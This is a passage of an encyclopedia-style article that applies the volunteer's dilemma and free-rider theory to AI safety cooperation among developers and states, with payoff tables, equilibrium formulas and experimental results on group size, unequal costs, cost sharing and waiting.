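# The Volunteer's Dilemma and Free-Riding in AI Safety Cooperation among Developers and States

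## Shared benefits, private costs and the basic games

The volunteer's dilemma and free-riding are ideas from game theory and economics about acts that benefit a whole group but burden whoever performs them. In a volunteer's dilemma, one member's act is enough for everyone, and each member would rather someone else performed it. Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Both ideas help explain why companies and governments that all want to avoid an AI disaster may still do too little to prevent one.

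Suppose a company has finished training a new AI model and must decide whether to hold it back for three more months of testing. The delay would make a serious accident less likely, protecting the company's customers, its rivals and people who have never heard of it, but only the company would lose revenue. A rival that released its own model on schedule would share in the lower risk and could pick up some of the company's customers in the meantime. Developers have faced similar decisions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced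 AI models to improve safety*.

The players are the few developers that build the most capable AI systems and the states that could regulate them, chiefly the United States and China. A developer can delay a release or pay for more tests. A state can impose rules that slow its own companies while companies elsewhere carry on.

Developers and states all have reason to fear a catastrophic AI accident, in which a system does something its developer did not intend and causes harm too large or too lasting for anyone to repair. Deliberate misuse is a different danger. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of an AI with a faulty reward function (a badly chosen score that it learns to maximise) operating inside a critical system, such as one that controls power grids or nuclear weapons.

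In most industries, the maker of a dangerous product eventually pays for the danger, because buyers go elsewhere, victims sue or regulators step in. Askell and colleagues doubted that these pressures would work as well on AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often the developer cannot either. Many victims would never have bought anything from the company. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that amount. A delay can therefore be worth much more to the world than to the developer that pays for it.

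### Public goods and Olson's argument

A public good, such as street lighting, is a benefit that nobody in a group can be excluded from and that one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. A lower chance of catastrophe fits this definition well because no developer can reserve it for its own customers, and one country's safety does not reduce another's.

*The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a member can contribute to such a good by giving up resources or by forgoing something that would have benefited it. Funding safety research that others may use is an example of the first, and delaying a model is an example of the second. The entry's definitions also allow for a free-rider problem without any free-riding. If every member leaves it to the others to contribute, the good is never produced, so no one can free-ride on it.

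In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on what would be good for them. Social scientists had previously taken for granted that they would. Olson's argument depends on the share of the benefit that one member receives. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C the cost of supplying it, and F the fraction of V that goes to a particular member. That member gains by supplying the good alone if F × V is greater than C.

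Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and is worth 100 to the group. Any member who receives more than a tenth of the benefit would gain by paying for the measure alone. In a group of five equal members, each receives a fifth of the benefit, or 20, so any of them would gain. In a group of fifty equal members, each would get back only 2 after paying 10, so none has a reason to pay, even though the measure is worth ten times its cost to the group.

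Even a member that does pay will stop too early. It buys protection until the next unit costs as much as its own share of the extra benefit, but the group would be better off if it continued until the next unit cost as much as the extra benefit to everyone. Large groups also face the expense of organising, since somebody has to find the members and bargain over who pays what before any of the good exists. Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of the amount that is best for it.

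Olson sorted groups into three classes. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to supply the good alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member does, but there are few enough members to notice who is contributing, and the outcome depends on whether they manage to organise. A "latent" group is too large for anyone to notice a single contribution, and it will get nothing without coercion or a reward that goes only to contributors. A handful of developers, or two leading states, would seem to fall into one of the first two classes, so Olson's theory gives less reason for pessimism about AI than his reputation might suggest. Sociologists have since disputed his claim about size, arguing that a bigger group has more resources and is more likely to contain someone for whom supplying the good alone makes sense.

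Olson also observed that firms selling in the same market want fewer competitors, because each sale by one firm is lost to the others, but want as many allies as possible when they lobby for lower taxes. AI developers are in both positions at once, since they compete for the same customers and share an interest in avoiding catastrophe. A developer that delays may therefore lose customers to the companies it is protecting.

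The other remark is in a footnote about privileged groups. Olson noted that even if every member of a group would gain by paying the full cost alone, each might refuse in the mistaken belief that someone else would pay. He thought it unlikely that all of them would make this mistake permanently. That is reassuring for a tax rebate or a tariff, two of his usual examples, because the group can try again next year, but less so for an irreversible accident, where the group may have only one period to find out that nobody has acted.

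### Three games with the same choices

Game theory describes situations in which each party has to guess what the others will do. A game lists the players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player, counting everything that player cares about. An action is a dominant strategy if it is the player's best choice whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. It may still be bad for everyone. A player can also use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as a penalty taker might do to keep the goalkeeper guessing.

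Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between "act" (delay a release for more testing) and "wait" (release on schedule and leave the delaying to the other). Acting lowers a developer's payoff by 3. If both act, each avoids expected losses worth 4, so each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If both wait, each gets 0. These payoffs are the same in all three games that follow, which differ only in how much protection a single delay provides. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

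In the **prisoner's dilemma** one delay buys half the protection, worth 2 to each developer.

| | B: act | B: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **A: act** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A: wait** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A self-interested player should wait, because waiting gives a higher payoff whether the other player acts (2 rather than 1) or waits (0 rather than −1). Promises and good information don't change these payoffs, so a remedy has to, for instance through fines, liability or the prospect of later retaliation.

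In the **stag hunt** one delay buys nothing, and the protection arrives only if both developers act.

| | B: act | B: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **A: act** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A: wait** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, a player should act if it thinks the probability that the other will act is above three quarters. Both acting is already an equilibrium, so the players need assurance about each other more than they need penalties.

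In the two-player **volunteer's dilemma** one delay buys all the protection, and a second adds nothing.

| | B: act | B: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **A: act** | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **A: wait** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player should act if it expects the other to wait, and otherwise wait. The players need a way to settle which of them acts, perhaps with compensation for that player, because a rule that made both act would delay one of them unnecessarily.

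In the tables, the game the developers are playing depends on h, the value to each developer of a single delay. A developer gains by delaying alone if h is above 3. It gains by joining a rival that is already delaying if the extra protection, 4 − h, is above 3, which means that h is below 1. So the developers are in a stag hunt when h is below 1, a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 1 and 3, and a volunteer's dilemma when it is above 3. People who disagree about which game developers are playing may therefore have a factual disagreement about how much safer the world becomes when only one developer is careful.

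Competition for customers also changes the incentives. Suppose a developer that waits while its rival acts also takes business worth m from that rival. If m is greater than 1, waiting becomes the dominant strategy in all three tables. In the volunteer's dilemma with m equal to 2, for example, a lone volunteer would end up with −1 instead of 1 and would do better to let the risk stand. A developer may sincerely believe that its own delay would protect everyone and still face a prisoner's dilemma because of the market rather than the hazard.

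Free-riding can occur outside the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police service funded by millions of people. Each of them may have a reason to avoid paying, yet the same person might gladly join a local patrol if there were no police at all. Not contributing is then the better choice only if enough others contribute, so it is not a dominant strategy as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, but there is still a free-rider problem. In the game of chicken, a close relative of the two-player volunteer's dilemma, each player wants the other to give way. The entry classes chicken as a collective action problem but not a free-rider problem, because no jointly produced good is at stake. The volunteer's dilemma between developers does involve such a good, so a developer that waits while the other contributes is free-riding in the ordinary sense.

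### How the framing entered debate about AI

In 2019 Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. They named five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to cooperate ("high trust"), gains more when all cooperate ("shared upside"), loses less by cooperating alone ("low exposure"), gains less by exploiting a rival that cooperates ("low advantage"), and suffers more when nobody cooperates ("shared downside"). The last four conditions correspond to the four cells of a payoff table, and trust is the probability that a player assigns to the other's choice. They were deliberately pessimistic, mostly treating companies as if they were motivated only by profit and assuming at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first. They add in footnotes that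 more trust makes a player less willing to cooperate in games where each player wants to do the opposite of the other. The volunteer's dilemma is such a game. Four years later, after an open letter had asked developers to stop training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, the philosopher Tim Juvshik called AI research a free-rider problem. He argued that companies that ignored the pause would get ahead and also benefit from the safer development that others had paid for. He expected the same between countries, with China and Japan free to continue if the United States regulated alone, and concluded that only enforceable rules would work. Juvshik described AI itself as the public good, which is hard to accept for a product whose owner can charge for access. His argument works better if the public good is the lower risk. His case for enforcement also assumes something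 like the first of the three tables, where waiting is best whatever the others do.

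## How the volunteer's dilemma works

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) described the game for a group of any size in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of N players decides whether to act without knowing what the others have decided. If at least one acts, every player receives a benefit b. Each player that acts incurs a cost c, which is smaller than b. Extra volunteers also incur the full cost, although they add nothing to the benefit. In the two-developer game above, N was 2, b was 4 and c was 3.

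A player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on whether anyone else acts:

| | Nobody else acts | At least one other player acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | b − c | b − c |
| **Wait** | 0 | b |

A player does better by acting if nobody else acts, because b − c is more than 0, and by waiting if somebody else acts, because b is more than b − c. The game therefore has no dominant strategy, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, and Diekmann used this to distinguish it from other social traps.

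If all the players act, or all wait, any one of them would gain by switching. When exactly one player acts, nobody gains by switching, because the volunteer would lose b − c by stopping and any other player would lose c by joining in. Any of the N players could be the volunteer, so there are N equilibria of this kind. All of them are efficient, but the volunteer gets b − c while everyone else gets b, so each player prefers the equilibria in which somebody else acts. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, calls this a bargaining problem. Unless the players have unequal costs or benefits, nothing in the game makes one of them the natural volunteer.

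Players who could make a binding agreement might draw lots to choose the volunteer. Each would then have a 1 in N chance of volunteering and an average payoff of b − c/N. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational solution only if the players can communicate freely. Developers can talk to each other, but one may have to decide on a release before it knows its rivals' plans, or may not believe what they tell it.

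### The chance that nobody acts

Without an agreement, identical players can take different roles only by chance, so game theorists usually look for a mixed strategy that is the same for everyone. Let q be the probability that any one player waits.

A player that acts gets b − c for certain. A player that waits gets b unless all N − 1 of the others wait too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Waiting is therefore worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

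In a mixed equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same. If acting were worth more, every player would act for certain, and then waiting would be better. If waiting were worth more, every player would wait for certain, and then acting would be better. So:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

Multiplying out the right-hand side and cancelling b leaves c = b × q^(N−1), which means that q^(N−1) = c/b. The probability that a given player waits is therefore:

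q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts if all N players wait. The probability of that is q^N, or:

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose the benefit to each player is five times the cost, so that c/b is 0.2.

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

Failure becomes more likely when more players are able to prevent it. A player is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the chance that all the others wait is c/b, or 20% here, so when another player joins, each has to wait more often to keep that chance at 20%. The group fails if everyone waits, so the chance of failure is 20% multiplied by q, the chance that the remaining player also waits. With two players this is 20% of 20%, or 4%. As the group grows, q approaches 1 and the chance of failure approaches but never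 reaches 20%. The average number of volunteers stays at about 1.6, but a large group more often has several volunteers or none.

Players do badly in this equilibrium. Acting and waiting are worth the same, so each player expects b − c. With five players, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, each expects 8, compared with 9.6 if they drew lots to decide who acts. Diekmann noted that the mixed strategy earns no more than the cautious strategy of always acting, which guarantees b − c and so has the best worst-case outcome. Raub adds that the game theorist John Harsanyi's theory of rational play recommends acting for this reason, even though everyone acting is not an equilibrium.

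Diekmann also considered "superrationality", an idea he took from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. A superrational player assumes that the others will reason exactly as it does, and picks the probability of waiting that would be best if everyone used it. That probability is (c/(Nb))^(1/(N−1)). In the five-player example, each player would wait 45% of the time instead of 67%, and the chance that nobody acts would fall from 13% to less than 2%. But the other four players would then all wait only 4% of the time, so a player that cared only about its own payoff would do better to wait.

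The mixed equilibrium can apply even though companies do not decide at random whether to delay a release. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, mentions that economists often treat it as the result of learning over many rounds, but that it can also represent players' uncertainty about each other. The second interpretation suits developers better, since they may have only one chance to get a decision right. Under it, each developer in the example above would think there was a 20% chance that all its rivals would wait.

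### Experiments on group size

Psychologists had studied a similar situation before Diekmann's paper. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. The students then heard a recording of another participant who seemed to have a seizure and asked for help. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. They could not find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

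Eighty-five percent of the students who thought they were alone reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out about two minutes in. That fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were. The students who did nothing were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do.

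These figures show that each person was less likely to help when others were present, but the victim needed only one helper. Each session had a single real participant, so Darley and Latané had to calculate what a whole group would have done. If the listeners decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance that one listener helps and n is the number of listeners. For help given before the voice cut out, this gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. The extra people almost exactly made up for the lower chance that each would help, but they made the response slower. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had helped, but none of those who thought that four others were listening had.

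The seizure experiment had no measurable b or c, so it could not test the formula. Economists have since run the game with money. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, used groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people, who played it 20 times. People in larger groups volunteered less often, as the formula predicts. But larger groups also ended up without a volunteer less often, and the formula predicts the opposite.

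Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. She had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone in a group volunteered, everyone in it earned 10 euros. Volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share the mixed equilibrium predicts.

| Group size | Cost 5 euros: volunteered | Cost 5 euros: predicted | Cost 8 euros: volunteered | Cost 8 euros: predicted |
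|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

Beyond groups of three, group size had no consistent effect on volunteering. In equilibrium, groups of 15 or more would have no volunteer nearly half the time at the lower cost and about four-fifths of the time at the higher cost, but every one of these groups had a volunteer. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the group results alone are weak evidence. The individual choices are more convincing, because if each of a hundred people has a one in five chance of volunteering, it is practically impossible for nobody to volunteer.

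Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, had reported a similar pattern. According to Kopányi-Peuker, he gave questionnaires to 203 people, telling them they had between 1 and 100 fellow players, and they too volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reports that all of Franzen's groups of more than nine people got the benefit. Sources disagree about whether his participants played for real money. Kopányi-Peuker describes payments after the experiment, while Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, say the payments were hypothetical, both in his study and in the experiments Diekmann published in 1986. Raub lists Diekmann's experiments among those in which individuals volunteered less in larger groups but those groups did not fail more often.

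In some settings, group size does not affect even an individual's willingness to volunteer. *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2022) reports a field experiment with more than 2,000 workers in an online labour market, in which workers were as willing to volunteer in large teams as in small ones.

So people tend to volunteer less in larger groups, but the experiments contradict the prediction that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer. Small groups also failed often. In Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three, a third had no volunteer at the lower cost and 59% had none at the higher cost. Guha also reports results from an experiment by Healy and Pate in which volunteering cost a quarter of the benefit. In pairs, 51% of participants volunteered, compared with an equilibrium rate of 75%. If the two people in each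 pair chose independently, about 24% of pairs would have had no volunteer, compared with a predicted 6%. The same calculation for groups of six gives 17%, slightly below the predicted 19%.

### Why large groups do better than predicted

In equilibrium, each player becomes much less likely to act as the group grows. In the example with c/b = 0.2, each member of a group of 100 acts only 1.6% of the time. If each acted 5% of the time instead, the chance that nobody acted would fall from 20% to 0.6%. Researchers disagree about what could keep the rate at that higher level.

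Goeree and colleagues attribute this result to random error. In their model, people usually choose the option that is better for them, but they are more likely to choose the worse one when the difference is small. In a large group, even a few people who volunteer by mistake are enough to secure the benefit for everyone. They also found that participants differed a good deal in how willing they were to volunteer, so random error cannot explain the whole result.

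Guha suggests that some people are cautious and always volunteer, because they prepare for the worst case, in which nobody else acts. The rest know roughly how common cautious people are and count on them, so they volunteer less as the group grows and eventually stop. Kopányi-Peuker's questionnaire gives this argument some support, since volunteers agreed more strongly that they had wanted to secure their own earnings than that they had wanted to make everybody better off.

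Relying on cautious people is risky if there are fewer of them than everyone thinks. In one of Guha's examples, the cost is a tenth of the benefit, and the ordinary players expect a fifth of the group to be cautious when only a tenth are. In a group of six, the ordinary players all wait, and 40% of the time nobody acts. In the same game without any cautious people, nobody would act 6% of the time. The risk disappears in a group of ten, but only because Guha assumes that such a group contains exactly one cautious person. If chance decided who was in the group, 35% of groups of ten would have none. The example suggests that developers could fail to act if each relied on a rival with a reputation for caution.

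Other people may want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave $10 to all but one member of a group, then let anyone give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, to help the unlucky member, leaving each of them with $9 or $6. Only one person would have to pay, and participants could offer immediately, wait until the last moment or refuse. The researchers classed those who offered at the first possible instant as "let-me-do-it" types, because someone who only wanted the job done would have waited to see whether someone else would do it. These types made up between 15% and 36% of participants. Their share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters told everyone in the room who had paid. When helping cost $4, announcing the payer's name made little difference.

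Unlike the volunteers in Diekmann's game, the helpers in this experiment gained no money from the good deed, so the shares may not be exactly the same in his game. But they show why this explanation works better for large groups than for small ones. If 15% of people are let-me-do-it types, a random group of 50 will almost certainly include at least one, but a random group of five will have none 44% of the time.

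Guha mentions two further explanations from other researchers. People may feel guilty about not helping, or they may follow a rule of thumb, trying both options and then sticking with whichever paid better the first time. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, and several could be true at once. Companies may also behave differently from the people in them. Economics students volunteered less than others in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, which might mean that people used to calculating payoffs are more willing to leave the job to someone else. However, the economics students' choices did not follow the equilibrium either.

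### Estimating b, c and N for AI developers

N is the easiest of the three to estimate because only a few developers build the most capable models. But the right number depends on the measure. University researchers could also publish a better safety test, so N for that measure would be larger than the number of developers. For delaying a model, N may be one, since a developer that is well ahead may be the only one with a model dangerous enough to be worth delaying. If a measure works only when several developers take it, the volunteer's dilemma no longer applies, because it assumes that one volunteer is enough. A mistake about N does not change the formula's result much. With c/b at 0.2, going from five players to ten raises the chance of failure from 13% to 17%. But a small N makes the experiments with three or six players more relevant than those with a hundred, which had more reassuring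 results.

A developer can roughly estimate its own c. The cost of a three-month delay includes three months of lost profit on the new model and the cost of the extra testing. The number of customers who would switch permanently to a rival is harder to predict. Outsiders know less about these costs, and a developer that hopes another will volunteer has a reason to exaggerate its own.

Even a developer that gains from its own delay may also be harmed by falling behind. Konrad and Morath (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations*, modelled a population in which players with higher payoffs tend to replace the others over time. Volunteering never improves a player's payoff relative to the rest, since they get the same benefit without bearing the cost. Between any two types of player, the type that volunteers less is therefore more likely to take over. With two players and a benefit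 worth twice the cost, it does so at most two-thirds of the time, and its advantage shrinks as the benefit grows relative to the cost. Konrad and Morath's examples of volunteers include firms that develop technologies from which their whole industry can learn. An AI developer's payoff would be compared with those of the companies it competes with for investors, staff and customers.

There is no good way to estimate b. It is the amount by which a measure reduces the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be for the developer. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are no accident records for estimating how much three more months of testing would help.

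A company that cares only about money cannot lose more than it is worth, which limits b. If a delay costs such a company 1% of its value, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a ruinous accident by more than one percentage point for b to exceed c, and by five points for c/b to be as low as 0.2. If the reduction were smaller than one point, the company would not volunteer whatever its rivals did, so it would not be in a volunteer's dilemma. Managers who also cared about their own lives or other people's would put b higher. This difference in c/b matters much more than a mistake about N. With five players, raising c/b from 0.2 to 0.75 raises the chance that nobody acts from 13% to 70%.

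## Unequal players, shared costs and waiting

The formula for the mixed equilibrium applies when every player has the same cost and benefit. Developers differ in both, so each has its own cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) called players with a low ratio strong and those with a high ratio weak, and asked which would volunteer.

### Who acts when costs differ

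Suppose a strong player has a c/b of 0.1 and a weak player has a c/b of 0.4. As in the equal game, a player is indifferent between acting and waiting when the chance that the other waits equals its own c/b. For both to be indifferent, the weak player must wait 10% of the time and the strong one 40%. The strong player therefore acts 60% of the time and the weak one 90%.

The weak player acts more often than the strong one, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. Each player's probability of acting has to keep the other indifferent between acting and waiting, so it depends on the other player's cost, not its own. The strong player's cost is so low that it would consider waiting only if the weak player were almost certain to act. In this equilibrium both act 54% of the time, the weak player acts alone 36% of the time, the strong player acts alone 6% of the time, and nobody acts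 4% of the time. In Diekmann's example, three people see someone drowning in a lake. If only one of them can swim, then in equilibrium the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

He thought it more realistic to predict that the strongest player would act and the others would wait. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued that people who cannot communicate often settle on whichever solution stands out. In an unequal game the strongest player stands out, so everyone expects it to act.

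A theory by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten leads to the same outcome using a comparison called risk dominance. For each equilibrium, they multiply the amounts that each player would lose by departing from it alone. Suppose each player gains 10 if either volunteers, and volunteering costs the strong player 1 and the weak player 4. If the strong player volunteers, it would lose 9 by stopping and the weak player would lose 4 by joining in, so the product is 36. If the weak player volunteers, it would lose 6 by stopping and the strong player would lose 1 by joining in, so the product is 6. The equilibrium with the larger product, in which the strong player volunteers, is safer for players who are unsure of each other. The strong player then gets 9 and the weak player gets 10, an imbalance that also causes arguments over burden sharing in alliances.

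Diekmann tested the two predictions on 328 students at the University of Mannheim, each of whom filled in a questionnaire about one version of the game. The benefit was 100 points. He told the students that points would become money, although he never matched them with real partners. The table shows the results for pairs, leaving out the few students who misunderstood the payoffs.

| Own cost | Other player's cost | Predicted to act (mixed equilibrium) | Acted |
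|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |
| 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |

Strong players acted much more often than weak ones, and the gap widened as the difference in their costs grew. Healy and Pate later found the same pattern. The equilibrium more accurately predicted how often nobody would act. If the students had been paired at random, nobody would have volunteered in 4% of pairs with costs of 10 and 50 (5% predicted) and 15% of pairs with costs of 20 and 80 (16% predicted).

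The results also matter for deciding which player to subsidise. In the mixed equilibrium, subsidising the strong player doesn't change that player's behaviour but makes the weak player volunteer more often. In the experiment, however, cutting one player's cost from 50 to 10 raised that player's rate of volunteering from 61% to 95% and lowered the partner's from 61% to 19%.

Results were less consistent in groups of five. When one strong player had a cost of 40 and four weak players had a cost of 50, 30% of the strong players and 56% of the weak players acted. Diekmann suspected that the 56% was a fluke, since only 28% had acted when all five players had a cost of 50, and he wanted the experiment repeated. Alternatively, a small cost advantage may single out one player less clearly in a group of five than in a pair.

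In *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019) reanalysed these data and ran their own experiment, which included groups of three. Risk dominance predicts that the strong player will act in every unequal version of Diekmann's game, so it cannot explain why strong players acted 95% of the time in one version and 30% in another. The mixed equilibrium also failed to explain the results. A random-error model like that of Goeree and colleagues fitted best, though no single theory explained all the results. Their conclusion counts against a strict rule that the strongest player always acts, but it is compatible with a looser rule that a player with a large and obvious advantage probably will.

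Kawagoe and colleagues also showed that groups of more than two may have no equilibrium in which everyone chooses at random. For example, there is none when one player has a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.1 and the other four have a ratio of 0.4. If the four weak players chose at random among themselves, all of them would wait 29% of the time, and the strong player would rather act, at a cost of a tenth of its benefit, than accept that risk. The odd prediction that the strongest player acts least is therefore mainly a problem for pairs and for larger groups of fairly similar players.

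All of this assumes that players know each other's costs. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied players who know only their own. They found that enlarging the group never lowers a player's expected payoff, whatever that player's cost, even when it makes success less likely. As the group grows, everyone's expected payoff approaches what a lone player with the lowest possible cost would get. This is encouraging for large groups, which will probably include someone with a very low cost, but a handful of developers may not include such a player.

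### Sharing the cost

In Diekmann's model, each volunteer bears the full cost of volunteering, however many others volunteer. This fits calling the police but not painting a community centre, where each extra helper leaves less work for the rest. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) models volunteers who split a fixed cost equally.

When two players share the cost of acting, each bears c/2 if both act, and a player who acts alone bears c. If the other player waits with probability q, the average cost of acting is c × (1 + q)/2. Waiting forfeits the benefit b if the other player also waits, for an average loss of b × q. Setting the two equal gives q = c/(2b − c). With c/b at 0.2, each player waits 11% of the time, compared with 20% without sharing, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 4% to 1.2%. Weesie and Franzen proved that sharing always raises the chance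 of success, but that larger groups still do worse than smaller ones.

*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) assumes that costs fall much faster as the number of volunteers grows. A lone volunteer's cost is a fraction c of the benefit, and each of k volunteers bears a cost of c^k. If c is 0.2, a lone volunteer bears a cost of 0.2, two bear 0.04 each and three bear 0.008 each. The next table applies the three cost rules to the same example.

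| Players | Nobody acts: each pays in full | Nobody acts: equal shares | Nobody acts: cost synergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 13% | 4.4% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 17% | 5.7% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 19.7% | 6.9% | 0.04% |

With synergies, each player still volunteers less often as the group grows, but the group as a whole can do better, though only if the cost is low enough. When the cost is half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts rises from 11% with two players to 20% with five.

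Amir and colleagues had in mind navies that fight piracy, each patrolling the waters nearest its own coast, and whistleblowers, who are harder to punish when several come forward. But their rule is extreme. In the example, the combined cost to five volunteers is less than a hundredth of the cost to one acting alone, and few safety measures could become that much less costly. Developers could split the cost of building a shared safety test roughly equally. If they delay their models, the cost to each falls as others join, because customers have fewer rivals to switch to, but each still loses months of revenue however many take part.

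Weesie and Franzen tested equal cost sharing by mailing questionnaires to students at the University of Berne, and 465 returned usable answers. The students imagined being in groups of two, four or eight, with a benefit of 100 points and a cost of 40 or 80.

| Group size | Cost 40: full cost | Cost 40: shared | Cost 80: full cost | Cost 80: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 66% | 21% | 53% |
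| 4 | 24% | 41% | 18% | 25% |
| 8 | 24% | 22% | 15% | 29% |

Sharing the cost raised the proportion of people who volunteered in five of the six comparisons, most in pairs facing the high cost. As in other experiments, people in the larger groups volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts. Weesie and Franzen calculated from the individual answers that groups of eight sharing the high cost would succeed 94% of the time, compared with a prediction of 39%. Every student received 10 Swiss francs regardless of their answers, and each percentage is based on only about 40 answers.

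Volunteers could also share a cost by drawing lots, with the loser bearing all of it. On average this costs each volunteer the same as an equal split, so the choice matters only to players who care about risk. Those who dislike risk would volunteer more readily for an equal split. But Weesie and Franzen point out that people tend to take risks to avoid a loss, and they predict that a lottery would work better for preventing something bad. Their experiment did not test this. If they are right, developers might be more willing to draw lots to decide who delays a release than to each accept a shorter delay, provided that one full delay was enough to remove the danger.

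### Holding out for someone else

A developer that decides against a delay can change its mind later. Weesie (1994) explains in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that a rational player volunteers immediately or never if players cannot observe each other. If they can, each has to decide how long to wait, hoping that another will volunteer but losing something for as long as nobody does. Amir and colleagues trace this kind of contest to Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff (1984), whose players wait for one of them to slay a dragon and do not know each other's costs.

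A simplified calculation shows how long the wait might be. Suppose that each of N identical players loses w every month until someone acts, and that acting costs c once and ends the loss for everybody. Each player gives way at a constant rate r, meaning that its chance of acting in any short period is r times the length of that period. A player that holds out a little longer loses w per month. In return, it may save c, because each of the other N − 1 players may act first. It is indifferent between acting and holding out when the two are equal:

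w = (N − 1) × r × c

So each player gives way at the rate r = w/((N − 1)c). The group as a whole gives way N times as fast, and the average time until someone acts is:

(N − 1)c/(Nw)

If acting costs as much as six months of waiting, so that c/w is six months, the average wait is 3 months for two players and 4.8 months for five. The average never exceeds six months, however many players there are, but with five players there is a 29% chance that nobody has acted after six months.

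Each player is indifferent between waiting and acting at once, so each expects to lose c in total. Five players therefore expect to lose 5c between them, although the total would have been only c if one of them had acted on the first day.

The calculation assumes that the players are identical and know it, that they see immediately when someone acts, that one act is enough, and that c and w never change. It also treats waiting as a steady loss. For a catastrophe, w would be the monthly chance of an accident multiplied by the damage to the player. If that chance were 1% a month, an average wait of 4.8 months would expose everyone to an accident risk of almost 5%, and an accident might leave no player able to act.

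The same puzzle arises when players are unequal. Suppose c/w is two months for a strong player and eight months for a weak one. If each must keep the other indifferent between volunteering and waiting, the weak player gives way four times as fast and ends up volunteering 80% of the time. But Weesie reached the opposite conclusion in a 1993 model in which the players know each other's costs. According to Amir and colleagues, the player best placed to volunteer in that model does so immediately. A strong player that expects the weak one to hold out longer gains nothing by waiting.

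Some players may never give way. In the helping experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, about a fifth of the participants who were the only person able to help refused when helping cost $1, and about two-fifths refused when it cost $4. Waiting cost the participants nothing, so the experiment cannot show how long people hold out. But the refusals suggest a danger for developers, who cannot tell from outside whether a rival will act later or never.

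### Whether the front-runner gives way

The leading AI developer looks like the strong player because its closest rival needs time to match its current capability. If that takes six months, the leader could delay a model for three months and still release it first. A follower that delayed for three months would fall further behind and might lose the investors it needs to keep competing.

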